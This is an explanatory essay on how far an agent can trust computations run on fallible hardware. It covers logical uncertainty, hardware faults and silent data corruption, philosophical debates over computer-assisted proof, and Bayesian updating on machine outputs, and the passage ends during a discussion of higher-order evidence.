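# Reasoning about logic on physical hardware: how far an agent can trust its own computations

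## Logical facts, physical machines and the premise that connects them

Whether a number is prime does not depend on anything that happens in the world, but to find out, a brain or processor has to carry out a calculation, and both make mistakes. The central question in the study of reasoning about logic on physical hardware is how far an agent (a person or machine with beliefs and goals) can trust its own computations. The subject belongs partly to the philosophy of mathematics and computing and partly to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it takes for an agent to reason and act well.

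Suppose a program tests whole numbers for primality. A user types in a number of 200 digits, waits, and sees the word "prime" on the screen. Three statements are now easy to run together:

- The number is prime.
- The program, as a mathematical object, outputs "prime" for this number.
- This machine displayed "prime".

The display was an event that happened at a particular time and place and could have gone differently. None of this is true of the number's primality or of the program's output in the mathematical sense. A program is a finite list of instructions with exact meanings, so its output for a given input follows from the list even if nobody runs it.

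Any of the three can differ from the others. If the programmer made a mistake, the program may output "prime" for a composite number, and a machine that runs it perfectly will display that wrong answer. If a memory cell flips at the wrong moment, the machine may display "prime" although the program's correct output is "composite". The two errors can also cancel out, leaving an answer that is correct only by luck. The user sees only the display and has to infer the other two from it.

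A logical fact, such as a digit of pi or the output of a primality test, follows from axioms or the definition of a program. An empirical fact could have been otherwise, and an agent learns it by observation. Facts about the agent's own machine, such as whether its memory is working correctly today, are empirical.

### Uncertainty without missing evidence

An agent can know every axiom of arithmetic and still not know whether a particular 200-digit number is prime, because it has not done the computation or lacks the resources to do it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces this problem, called logical uncertainty, with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows which algorithm the computer implements can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. She may not know the input, because it was set by a coin toss she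 did not see. Or she may know the input but not have worked out what follows from it, as when the algorithm computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. She can resolve her uncertainty about the digit by reasoning alone, but to resolve her uncertainty about the toss she has to look at the coin.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a theorem of arithmetic, and since any statement implies a theorem, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, whose beliefs are probabilities that she revises by Bayes' theorem, must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and no real reasoner meets it.

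Dropping the demand does not by itself give a working theory. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their world, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. They report that if an agent accepts the inconsistency and updates on each new proof as it arrives, its beliefs swing wildly instead of approaching reasonable estimates. The best-studied fix is the logical inductor, a sequence of probabilities for logical sentences that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit.

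In an early, abridged draft of their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues contrast a coin with a computation by noting that, about logical facts, "reasoning alone in a dark room can change your beliefs over time." This is right about evidence from outside the room, since the reasoner can make up her mind about pi without any new observation of the external world. But she is herself a physical thing. When she works through a long multiplication in her head and changes her mind, the change comes from a process in her brain, and her new belief deserves trust only if that process carried out the arithmetic correctly. Even in a dark room, fatigue can cause errors, as can a failing chip if the reasoner is a computer.

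The example with the two wires has the same gap. The person in it *knows* what algorithm the computer implements, so the example leaves out uncertainty about whether the computer on the table really does implement that algorithm on this run, with this input. Garrabrant and colleagues write that practical situations usually mix empirical and logical uncertainty, and that their paper deals only with the logical part.

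### The hardware premise

People who rely on a computed result usually have an argument of the following kind in the back of their minds.

1. Algorithm A has property X. (This is a theorem.)
2. This machine runs A.
3. So this machine's outputs have property X.

In the case of the 200-digit number, A is the primality test, and X is the property of answering "prime" only for primes. The argument is valid, and a mathematician can prove its first premise without using a computer. But "This machine runs A" is a claim about a particular physical machine, and no proof about A can establish it. This is the hardware premise, the empirical assumption that a given machine really carried out a given computation.

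To support a particular displayed answer, the premise that the machine "runs A" must mean that it carried out A on this input, on this occasion, and displayed the result unaltered. As a general description of a machine, the phrase may mean only that the machine nearly always does what A prescribes, which isn't enough here. For example, if a fault changed one digit of the input number on its way into memory, the machine may have run A flawlessly on the wrong number.

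Engineers who prove software correct have had to write the premise down. The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, has a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. *seL4*, which first reported the proof, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. The project's current list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, no longer includes the compiler on some processor architectures, because an automatic tool now verifies its output. The list still includes the hardware, which must work as the formal model predicts, free of tampering and within its operating conditions. If a cosmic ray changes the memory at random, the predictions of the proof no longer apply. The project expects that further assumptions could be removed, but that some bottom layer of assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people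 will have to validate it by means other than proof.

People have long disagreed about how much this undermines program verification. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that the idea of verifying programs rests on an equivocation. He held that algorithms are logical structures, so we can prove things about them. Programs, by which he meant the things in a computer's memory that make it act, are causal models of those structures, and deduction cannot prove how they will behave. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance. *Deductive program verification (a practitioner's commentary)* (1992) goes further and argues that because real computers do not satisfy the assumptions behind an algorithm and its proof, the proof cannot even be relevant to what happens when the program runs.

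Paulson (2025), who builds tools for such proofs, replies in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that physicists also prove theorems about mathematical models of the world, and then test those models against the world. He argues that proofs about programs work the same way, so Fetzer's argument applies only to people who think verification makes testing unnecessary. Paulson acknowledges that testing is hard. Driving a car on an ordinary road gives a fair idea of how it will handle a steep hill, but a computer is more like a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

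Fetzer was right that the argument needs a second premise, about the hardware, and that this premise is not a theorem. That does not make proofs irrelevant to running programs. Someone who has a proof of the theorem and good reason to believe the hardware premise has good reason to believe the conclusion. She cannot be certain of it, and how confident she can be depends on the machine.

### Agents that consist of ordinary matter

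So far the machine has been a tool on somebody's desk. The problem becomes harder to step around when the machine is the reasoner.

In older formal models of rational action, the environment cannot damage the reasoner. Demski and Garrabrant compare the agent in these models to a man playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself. The standard mathematical version is AIXI, developed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It weighs every computable environment that might be producing its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of those environments can contain it.

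An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it reasons about, and that world can change the agent's parts. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such an agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and its parts are similar to the parts of everything else. The last feature makes the hardware premise relevant. AIXI's hypotheses are all about which observations and rewards will follow which actions, so it cannot consider the possibility that the part of it that multiplies has broken. An embedded agent can consider this in the same way that it can consider a fault in somebody else's pocket calculator.

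Demski and Garrabrant mention a common observation that an AI might know its own source code perfectly and still not perfectly know the hardware it runs on. Source code is a mathematical object, so an agent that knows it can, given enough thought, work out what the program outputs, but the code does not determine what the physical machine does. The agent cannot solve this problem by modelling itself down to the last transistor, because a complete model of the agent would have to be as big as the agent.

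The two kinds of uncertainty also interfere with each other. To test its multiplying circuit, an agent compares the circuit's products with the correct ones, but the correct products are logical facts, which the agent ordinarily learns by multiplying. Demski and Garrabrant make the more general point that a reasoner who does not know what a hypothesis implies does not know how much credit to give it when evidence comes in.

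### Kinds of hardware fault

A hardware fault here means any event or defect that makes a machine's physical behaviour differ from the program it is meant to run. Engineers have worked on a common vocabulary for faults and their effects since 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, set out a refined version in 2004 that distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a weak transistor. An error is a wrong value inside the system. A failure occurs when an error leads to the user receiving an incorrect result. Many errors never cause a failure. *Resilience Design Patterns* (2016) gives the example of radiation flipping a bit in a number that the program then multiplies by zero.

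Some faults are transient. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective processors by researchers at Stanford and Google, describes the usual mechanism. A neutron from a cosmic ray, or an alpha particle from the chip's packaging, releases charge in the silicon and flips a stored value without lasting damage to the chip. *Evaluating the Impact of SDC on the GMRES Iterative Solver* (2013) notes that the damage to the computation can still last, because later steps go on using the wrong value. Permanent faults include manufacturing defects, wear, and mistakes in the chip's design.

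A permanent fault often doesn't give the same wrong answer every time. Vavelidou and colleagues show why with a simulated processor in which they forced one signal permanently on, the signal that marks the next instruction's first operand as ready. They then ran the same multiplication twice on the same two numbers. The first time, the processor did not wait for the operand to arrive from memory and multiplied a leftover zero instead. By the second time, the operand had arrived and the product was correct. Real defects behave similarly. Among the defective servers the team analysed, only one reproduced its errors when the test was a single instruction; the rest needed longer sequences, in some cases whole programs. A recent correct answer, even to the same question, is therefore weaker evidence for the hardware premise than it seems.

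Faults also differ in whether they are detected. Much computer memory carries extra check bits, which let the hardware correct one flipped bit and report two. A crash or an error message is a nuisance but creates no false belief, whereas silent data corruption does, because the machine delivers a wrong result without any error signal. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), which reports investigations that Facebook began in 2018, describes hundreds of the company's processors that corrupted data silently and reproducibly. Engineers had long associated silent errors with stray radiation and so did not expect them to recur. Operators of large data centres now estimate that roughly one in a thousand chips is affected, according to Vavelidou and colleagues.

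The last distinction matters when comparing several runs or machines. Avižienis and colleagues call faults independent when they have different causes and related when they share one. A common-cause fault is a related fault that spoils several runs or copies in the same way, so their agreement is little evidence that the result is correct. Running a calculation on two identical machines helps guard against cosmic rays, because a particle that hits one will hardly ever cause the same error in the other. Manufacturing defects also tend to occur in different regions of different chips. A design mistake, however, is present in most or all of the chips in a batch. Intel's early Pentium processors had a design mistake that caused division errors, and a second Pentium would have given the same wrong quotient as the first. To protect against reproducible design faults, Avižienis and colleagues recommend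 using separately designed and built channels.

### Troubles that better hardware would not cure

A computer may wrongly output "prime" even when its hardware works correctly. If the error comes from a bug in the program, the machine did exactly what the program prescribes, so the hardware premise is true, but the supposed theorem that the program outputs "prime" only for primes is false. Every sound machine that runs the program will repeat the mistake, and a careful reader could find it by studying the code without running it.

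The border is less sharp than this suggests. A careful reader could find a logic mistake in a chip's design by checking it on paper. The mistake still counts as a hardware fault here, because programmers write for the processor described in the manual, but the chip behaves differently. A faulty compiler, which translates a correct program into an incorrect one, counts as a software fault because the machine runs the translation correctly. That is why the seL4 developers could replace trust in the compiler with a proof, but not trust in the hardware.

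The axioms could also be wrong. A proof that the primality test is correct starts from axioms, and if these were inconsistent, one could prove anything from them, including that a broken test is correct. Separately from its assumptions about the kernel and the hardware, seL4 lists the assumptions that its logic is consistent and that the proof-checking software checked its proof correctly.

Lack of computing time leaves an agent uncertain but does not give it a wrong answer. An agent that has not finished testing the 200-digit number would be uncertain even on flawless hardware. More time on the same machine resolves that uncertainty, but more time on a machine with a defective multiplier may only yield more wrong products. The agent may be unable to tell which of these problems it has, and they are not equally likely. The seL4 developers advise anyone who doubts their result to look first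 at the hardware and the low-level code, which they think are much more likely to cause problems than the logic or the proof checker.

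## Whether knowledge gained by computing is empirical

Someone who relies on an argument with an empirical premise normally gains only empirical knowledge of its conclusion. The hardware premise is empirical, so someone who learns from a computer that a number is prime seems to know this in much the same way as she knows the boiling point of water. Philosophers call such knowledge a posteriori, meaning that its justification depends on experience. Knowledge is a priori if its justification depends on reasoning alone, and mathematics has long been the standard example.

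*Revisiting 'The New 4CT Problem'* describes a traditional view that proofs give a priori and certain knowledge and that people can survey them, which roughly means going through the whole proof. Earlier opponents of this view, such as Mill and Quine, typically started from general doubts about a priori knowledge, but in 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued against it from a particular proof that nobody could check without a machine.

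### Tymoczko's argument from the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) explains the strategy. Mathematicians assume that some map needs five colours and consider the smallest such map. They list small patterns of regions, called configurations, at least one of which the map must contain. For each configuration, they show that if four colours are enough for the map without it, four colours are also enough for the whole map. The smallest counterexample therefore cannot exist. Appel and Haken reduced their list to 1,482 configurations, still far too many to check by hand, so they used computers at the University of Illinois to check each one.

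Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct what Tymoczko made of this. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Mathematicians traditionally expect a proof to convince them, to be surveyable, and to be formalisable (someone could write it out in a formal language).
2. The proof of the four-colour theorem is convincing and formalisable, but nobody can survey it, because a lifetime is too short to check the computer's calculations.
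3. Belief in the theorem therefore relies on computers, and confidence in computers rests on "a complex set of empirical factors".
4. So running the program was a kind of experiment, and mathematicians know the theorem only a posteriori.

Tymoczko thought it was the first such theorem. He concluded that mathematicians had to give up the beliefs that they know all theorems a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content, that it never relies on experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science.

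The argument depends most on its third step. Duede and Davey's *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* gives the premise behind this step as "Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims." Tymoczko saw this as a claim about the reliability of scientific equipment, which pure reasoning cannot establish. The premise combines the hardware premise with the assumption that careful programmers write correct programs. People worried about both in the 1970s. The mathematician Ellen Gethner told Quanta Magazine that sceptics asked what would happen if a power surge made the computer miss the one configuration that would have invalidated the proof.

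The second step is ambiguous because, as Secco and Pereira point out, Tymoczko sometimes uses "survey" to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. Plenty of long proofs on paper can't be taken in at a glance, and nobody calls them experiments. Tymoczko's argument therefore depends on the second meaning, since people have handed the step-by-step checking over to a machine.

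Mathematicians still use computers to prove the four color theorem. In March 2026, Carsten Thomassen and five colleagues posted a new proof that uses 8,202 configurations and took months of computing time. Thomassen says he would still like a proof that doesn't need a computer.

### Brains are hardware too

One reply is that people also make mistakes in proofs they can survey. Alfred Kempe published such a proof of the theorem in 1879, and nobody noticed that it was wrong for 11 years. People also did a large part of Appel and Haken's proof by hand. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (Paulson, 2023) notes that they had to investigate about ten thousand cases, that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work, and that nobody seemed bothered about errors there. Appel recalled that at an early presentation, listeners over 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while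 those under 40 could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was correct.

If relying on fallible hardware makes knowledge empirical, then knowledge gained by hand calculation is empirical too. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted this in 1980. According to Secco and Pereira, they held that calculation has empirical aspects whether a person or a machine does it, so the computer had introduced nothing new. Paul Teller, writing in the same year, instead thought that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. The possibility of a computer error gives us reason to doubt whether there is a correct proof, but if there is one, it is a proof in the old sense. Similarly, a good mathematician's proof does not become a different kind of thing because some reader can't follow it.

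Teller's distinction is sound, but it answers only part of Tymoczko's case. It shows that the concept of proof can stay as it was, but doesn't explain what entitles a mathematician to believe that a correct proof exists when she has only seen a printout. Dag Prawitz separated these questions in 2008. He agreed with Tymoczko that someone who relies on a big computation knows the theorem only a posteriori, but denied that this makes the knowledge less secure. A computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. This seems right, so "empirical" should not be read as "doubtful", because people know many empirical facts more securely than they know the result of a long sum done in their heads.

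### Burge on memory, testimony and machines

In a 1998 paper on computer proof and other minds, Tyler Burge denied that relying on a computer makes the resulting knowledge empirical. His argument starts with memory, and Duede and Davey, who largely agree with him, set it out in detail.

While proving a theorem, a mathematician uses a lemma that she remembers proving that morning. It is an empirical fact that she stood at a whiteboard then and that she has this memory now, but her proof does not contain the premise "my memory is reliable". If proofs needed that premise, mathematical papers would have to include claims about their authors' memories. She infers the lemma from the reasoning she remembers. Burge holds that she may do this without first testing her memory, and that her grounds remain a priori. Those grounds are also defeasible, so she loses them if she finds out that she misremembered.

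This rests on a distinction between justification and entitlement, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* describes as basic to much of Burge's work. A person has a justification for a belief when she can cite good reasons for it, but she can have an entitlement to it without being able to cite any. Burge applied the idea to what people learn from one another, and then, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes, extended it to the problem of other minds and to computer-aided proof. He counts memory, other people's words and some machines as resources for reasoning, and holds that a person may believe what she gets from them unless she has a reason not to.

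Appel and Haken's program qualifies because it went through the cases just as they would have done, only faster, and at any moment they could in principle have said which case it was on and what it was doing there. Duede and Davey call such a process mathematically transparent. A thermometer is an instrument that doesn't qualify, because trusting it goes beyond reasoning. Duede and Davey admit that people had to test the computer to establish that it could do this reasoning at all, but they argue that the ground for believing the theorem is the reasoning the computer carried out, not the tests. Even a neural network that had never misclassified a graph would give only inductive support for its next answer, since nobody knows what procedure it follows. Duede and Davey say the same of language models, unless a transparent program checks the proofs they produce.

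Lindauer (2003) raises an objection in *Solution (?) to Mathematical Certainty Problem*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. Suppose one machine prints a proof too long for anyone to read, and a second machine reports that the proof is sound. Has the user verified the proof, or only that the second machine reported this? He argues that knowing how the program is supposed to work does not help, because there may have been a power surge or a tiny flaw that matters only for very long numbers. He concludes that she can be confident but not certain.

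Burge can grant that, since the entitlement he describes was never supposed to be infallible. He and Tymoczko still disagree about the role of the hardware premise. Tymoczko counts it among the reasons for believing the theorem, so the user must have evidence for it, whereas Burge requires only that it go unchallenged. *The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs* also takes the a priori side, and rejects the arguments from the reliability of computers, from possible errors and from the "experimental" character of computing.

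Burge's account better describes what mathematicians do, since they don't cite reliability figures for their processors. An agent also couldn't verify all its faculties before using any of them, because it would need some faculty to do the verifying. But an entitlement to believe something "other things equal" doesn't specify an error rate. An agent has to rely on observation to learn whether its error rate is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, however philosophers classify its initial belief.

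### Proof as a physical process

Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini (1999), in *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics*, go further than Tymoczko. They accept that mathematical truths are objective and do not depend on the laws of physics. But they hold that mathematical knowledge depends entirely on knowledge of physics, because only physical objects, such as brains and computers, give anyone access to these truths.

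They argue that logic alone cannot explain why people trust a calculator. Nobody has tested one on every sum it can perform, and if anyone could, nobody would have needed to build it. People trust it because they have a theory of how its cog-wheels or circuits turn inputs into outputs, and physicists arrived at that theory by conjecture and experiment.

Quantum mechanics makes the dependence vivid. A half-silvered mirror reflects a photon half the time and lets it through half the time. If the two possible paths stand for 0 and 1, the mirror is a device that turns either input into a random output. Two random switches in a row should again give a random output. Yet two such mirrors in a row always turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. In quantum mechanics each route has an amplitude, a complex number, and physicists add the amplitudes of all the routes before squaring the size of the total to get a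 probability. A mirror keeps the value of the input with amplitude i/√2 and flips it with amplitude 1/√2. A photon can go from 0 back to 0 by being kept twice or flipped twice, so the total amplitude is

(i/√2 × i/√2) + (1/√2 × 1/√2) = −1/2 + 1/2 = 0.

The two routes to 0 cancel, so the photon never comes out there. No logician could have discovered by reasoning alone that it is possible to build a device that performs "not" when used twice.

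An ordinary computer can always keep a record of its steps, and that record can serve as a proof in the usual sense, a list of statements in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A quantum computer that relies on interference between computational paths may leave no such record. Deutsch and colleagues write that for some computations the printed list would fill the observable universe many times over. They conclude that a proof must now count as a physical process, the computation itself.

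That conclusion does not follow. Teller's distinction still applies, since an enormous proof may exist as a mathematical object and the quantum computer's output may be evidence that it exists. The claim that mathematical knowledge depends entirely on *knowledge* of physics is also too strong. Greek geometers had excellent proofs despite badly mistaken ideas about what brains do. Their knowledge required working brains, but not a theory of brains. The argument does succeed for the quantum computation that nobody can follow. Its user cannot claim, as Appel and Haken could, that the machine is going through the cases as she would. If she has no other way to check the answer, her reasons for believing it must include some physics.

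### Evidence that two and two make three

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argued in a 2007 essay that belief in even the simplest sums, not just in the results of long computations, depends on experience. He described what could convince him that 2 + 2 = 3. He might put two earplugs down beside two others and find three, with none having vanished, and get the same result with every other object he tried and in his own mental arithmetic. Experiences like these had convinced him that 2 + 2 = 4 in the first place, he argued, so different experiences could have convinced him of something else. He did not suggest that the sum itself would then be different, since a fact can be true unconditionally even if everyone's belief in it depends on evidence.

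One reader objected in the comments that earplugs are irrelevant. On this view, if two pebbles and two pebbles made three, ordinary arithmetic would not describe pebbles, though some other system might, and 2 + 2 = 4 would still follow from the axioms of arithmetic. The objection relies on the sound principle that how a belief was caused does not settle what it is about. For example, a child may learn to add with pebbles and still form beliefs about numbers.

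Another reader replied that checking a proof is a relevant experience too, even if no pebbles are involved. Suppose someone checks 2 + 2 = 3 by counting the symbols on each side, and keeps getting the same number for both. Other people get the same result, and so does a computer she builds from scratch. She would then have evidence about the theorem itself, or at least about which statements are theorems. If she had always made the same kind of mistake in checking proofs, she would now hold different beliefs about arithmetic and feel just as sure of them.

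This reply works, but it doesn't make arithmetic an experimental science. Two laboratories that get different boiling points for water can both be right, because the air pressure was different. But if a Pentium and another processor get different quotients for the same division, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the conditions. A third commenter made this point about brains, pencil and paper, and Babbage's Analytical Engine, arguing that changing the machine does not change the question. Facts about the machine are relevant only to whether its answer is correct.

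There is also a limit to how far an agent could follow Yudkowsky's evidence, because it would have to weigh that evidence with probability theory, which relies on arithmetic. An agent that came to doubt 2 + 2 = 4 would have to doubt the calculation that led it there. In practice, it would do better to suspect its eyes, memory or counting first.

### A calculator in a counterfactual world

If the evidence for a logical fact is a physical event, it is unclear how an agent should treat that evidence when it considers a situation in which the event went differently. Vladimir Nesov, who works on decision theory, posed this problem in 2011 with a thought experiment called Counterfactual Calculation.

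A student is taking a test that asks whether Q, a formula too complicated to work out by hand, is even. Before she calculates anything, she thinks even and odd are equally likely. She has an old calculator that is right 99% of the time and makes its errors at random. She types in the formula, the calculator shows "even", and she writes "even" on her sheet. Then Omega appears, a powerful and completely trustworthy being who features in many such puzzles. Omega asks her to consider the counterfactual in which the calculator, given the same formula on the same occasion, showed "odd". She must choose the answer that Omega will write on the test sheet in that counterfactual.

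A short argument supports "even". Whether Q is even is a logical fact, so it cannot differ between the two situations. The student is 99% sure that Q is even, so she should think the counterfactual calculator has probably made an error and have Omega write "even".

The argument for "odd" is that if she had seen "odd", she would have been justifiably 99% sure that Q was odd. Her actual run of the calculator is no better as evidence than the counterfactual run, so the sheet in each situation should show the answer the calculator gives there.

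It helps to count possible runs of the calculator, 100 for each answer to the question.

| | Runs that show "even" | Runs that show "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| If Q is even | 99 | 1 |
| If Q is odd | 1 | 99 |

The argument for "even" relies on the top row. The student's display makes her 99% sure that she is in that row, where Q is even in every run, including the one that shows "odd". The argument for "odd" relies on the right-hand column, where Q is odd in 99 runs out of 100.

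Several people pointed out in the discussion that which of these is appropriate depends on how Omega picked the counterfactual. If Omega changes only the word on the screen in the student's actual situation, the new word carries no information about Q, and she should choose "even". If Omega instead repairs a fault inside the calculator, and the display changes to "odd" as a result, the actual display was wrong and she should choose "odd".

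Nesov's version refers to every situation that fits the description, and the stakes matter too. Suppose Omega consults the student whenever she sees "even", and writes her choice on all the sheets in the right-hand column of whichever row is real. One sheet is at stake if Q is even, and 99 are at stake if Q is odd. If she fixes her policy before she touches the calculator, she gives each row a probability of one half, so choosing "odd" gets 49.5 sheets right on average and choosing "even" gets half a sheet right. If she waits until she has seen "even", choosing "even" has a 99% chance of getting one sheet right and choosing "odd" has a 1% chance of getting 99 right, so each choice gets 0.99 sheets right on average. If Omega will write on only one sheet, whichever row is real, "even" is right with 99% probability.

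Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. Such an agent chooses "odd" here. Nesov took this to mean that looking at a display gives something weaker than ordinary knowledge. The student can use what she saw to decide how to bet in the situation where she saw it, but she can't carry her confidence over to a situation where she saw something else.

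None of this depends on Q being mathematical. One commenter replaced the formula with a coin in a sealed box and the calculator with a scanner, and Nesov agreed that intuitions about the two cases were the same. He had used a logical statement to see whether the special authority of proof would make a difference.

To test this, he changed the example. The student now reaches "even" by a method that errs once in a trillion times, such as a carefully checked proof. In the counterfactual she has only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it shows "odd". Nesov held that an updateless agent would still defer to the old calculator, even though it seems she should go with the proof. If Q is even, the calculator shows "odd" in 10 runs out of 100, and if Q is odd, it does so in 90. A student who sets her policy in advance, without knowing whether Q is even or odd, gets more sheets right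 by choosing "odd".

This result depends on the strong assumption that Omega lets a very rare mistaken student decide for all 90 sheets. If Q is odd, the student will find a "proof" that it is even only once in a trillion times. If Omega consults her only as often as she finds such a proof, the odd case carries almost no weight and "even" wins easily. "Even" also wins if the method cannot fail, because then no student is ever mistaken. The variant therefore shows that a checked proof also comes from a process that could have gone wrong, though not that a proof is no better than an old calculator. It also shows that an agent reasoning about other outcomes of that process can't simply assume the outcome it got.

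### The truth of a theorem and the warrant for believing it

The truth of the theorem is not empirical in any of these cases, but an agent's warrant for believing it may be, because the warrant can depend on a physical event and on what the agent knows about the machine in which the event took place.

Tymoczko and Burge disagree about an agent that has no evidence that its machine is unreliable, but their disagreement matters much less once the agent has some. Suppose the user who saw "prime" on her screen then reads that her model of processor sometimes divides wrongly. She should become less sure that the number is prime, although she has learned nothing about numbers. Burge would agree, since the news defeats her entitlement. To regain her confidence, she needs to know how often the processor fails and whether the fault affects her program. An embedded agent that knows how often chips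 like its own corrupt data is in her position from the start.

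## How much to believe a result from a machine that may err

If a machine wrongly answers one in a hundred questions about whether a number is prime, a user who sees "prime" on her screen should be 99% confident in that answer only if she thought beforehand that "prime" and "composite" were equally likely. If primes are rare among the numbers she might have typed in, most of the machine's "prime" answers could be mistakes.

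Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. Let p be the probability that she gives to a statement before she runs the machine, and let e be the machine's error rate, which for now is the same for true statements and false ones. The machine may report "true" because the statement is true and nothing went wrong, which has probability p(1 − e). It may also report "true" because the statement is false and something did go wrong, which has probability (1 − p)e. To get her new probability, she divides the chance of a correct "true" by the chance of any "true":

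P(true | machine reports "true") = p(1 − e) / (p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e).

With e = 0.01 and p = 0.5, this is 0.495 / 0.5, or 99%. With p = 0.001 it is only about 9%. To see why, imagine 100,000 statements of which 100 are true. The machine reports "true" for 99 of the true ones, but also for 999 of the 99,900 false ones, so only 99 of its 1,098 positive reports are correct. (These calculations and the ones below are original, and they use round numbers rather than measurements of real machines.)

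Yuan (2016) notes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that, before anyone tests a large number N for divisibility, a reasonable guess at the probability that it is prime is 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 200-digit number this is roughly 1 in 460. If a machine with a 1% error rate then displays "prime", the probability rises to about 18%. If the user had already noticed that the number was odd, her starting probability would have been twice as high, and the same display would raise it to about 30%.

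A machine may make one kind of error more often than another. Fermat's primality test, for example, reports a number as prime only if a long calculation ends in exactly 1. A random fault in the calculation will rarely produce a 1, so faults would make the test reject primes far more often than accept composites. A user who sees "prime" mainly needs to know how often the machine displays "prime" for composite numbers, which may be much less often than it errs overall.

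### Running the calculation again

Suppose she repeats the run and gets the same answer. If errors in the two runs are independent, both runs are wrong with probability e² and both are right with probability (1 − e)². If p = 0.5 and the error rate e is 1%, her remaining doubt is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9801), or about 0.01%.

The second run helps much less if half of the error rate comes from a permanent fault. Suppose the machine has a 0.5% chance of having a defect that makes it answer this question wrongly every time, and that otherwise each run independently has about a 0.5% chance of error. Then both runs are wrong about 0.5% of the time, nearly always because of the defect, so the second run lowers the user's doubt only from 1% to about 0.5%.

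The difference is larger when the result was unlikely to begin with.

| Probability before any run | After one run | After two agreeing runs, independent errors | After two agreeing runs, half the error rate from a permanent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.99% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 16% |

More runs on the same machine hardly change the last column. If we start from 50%, ten agreeing runs still leave a doubt of about 0.5%. This is slightly higher than after two runs, because repeated runs are more likely to agree on a machine that always makes the same mistake than on one with only temporary errors.

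Repeating a computation protects better against independent errors when there are many possible wrong answers. If the machine computes a digit of pi twice and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, two independent errors seldom match, so the chance that two matching digits are wrong is only about 0.001%. A permanent fault could still produce the same wrong digit twice.

### Why a coherent reasoner cannot use the formula

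The formula treats the number's primality as uncertain to the user, like the result of an unseen coin toss. Standard probability theory does not allow this because it requires logical omniscience. A coherent assignment of probabilities, meaning one that obeys the theory's rules, gives every theorem of arithmetic probability 1.

New evidence cannot lower this. If T is a theorem and D is any evidence at all, then "T and D" is logically equivalent to D. Coherence requires equivalent statements to have equal probabilities, so

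P(T | D) = P(T and D) / P(D) = P(D) / P(D) = 1.

D might be the news that the processor divides wrongly, or that it has failed every test. A coherent user starts with p = 1 if the number is prime and p = 0 if it isn't, and the update formula then returns the same p for every error rate between 0 and 1. The machine's display can therefore change her beliefs about the machine but not about the number. For example, if she starts at p = 1 and the machine displays "composite", she concludes that it has malfunctioned.

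Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, points out that incoherence about theorems leads to incoherence about ordinary empirical claims, so an agent can't give up coherence for theorems alone. Suppose the user thinks a certain 200-digit number may be the code to a safe. If she is unsure whether the number is prime, she will be more confident that it is the code than that it is the code and prime. But if the number is in fact prime, these claims are equivalent, so she is incoherent about the safe as well.

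The rules can also be loosened too far. In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum notes that the philosophers Daniel Garber and Ellery Eells built versions of Bayesian theory that let agents doubt some logical truths but still require certainty about the simplest ones, such as those that depend only on "and", "or" and "not". He argues that some such requirement is needed, because a theory without any would put no constraints on reasoning. For instance, if an agent may doubt that "all humans are mortal" implies "Socrates is mortal", then learning that Socrates is mortal may not make her more confident that all humans are. A usable theory therefore has to let an agent doubt some calculations while relying on others.

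### Evidence about the reasoner

Philosophers have discussed the same conflict for human reasoners under the name "higher-order evidence", which is evidence about how well someone has reasoned or can reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a standard example. A pilot, Aisha, correctly reasons from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that at her altitude she is at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

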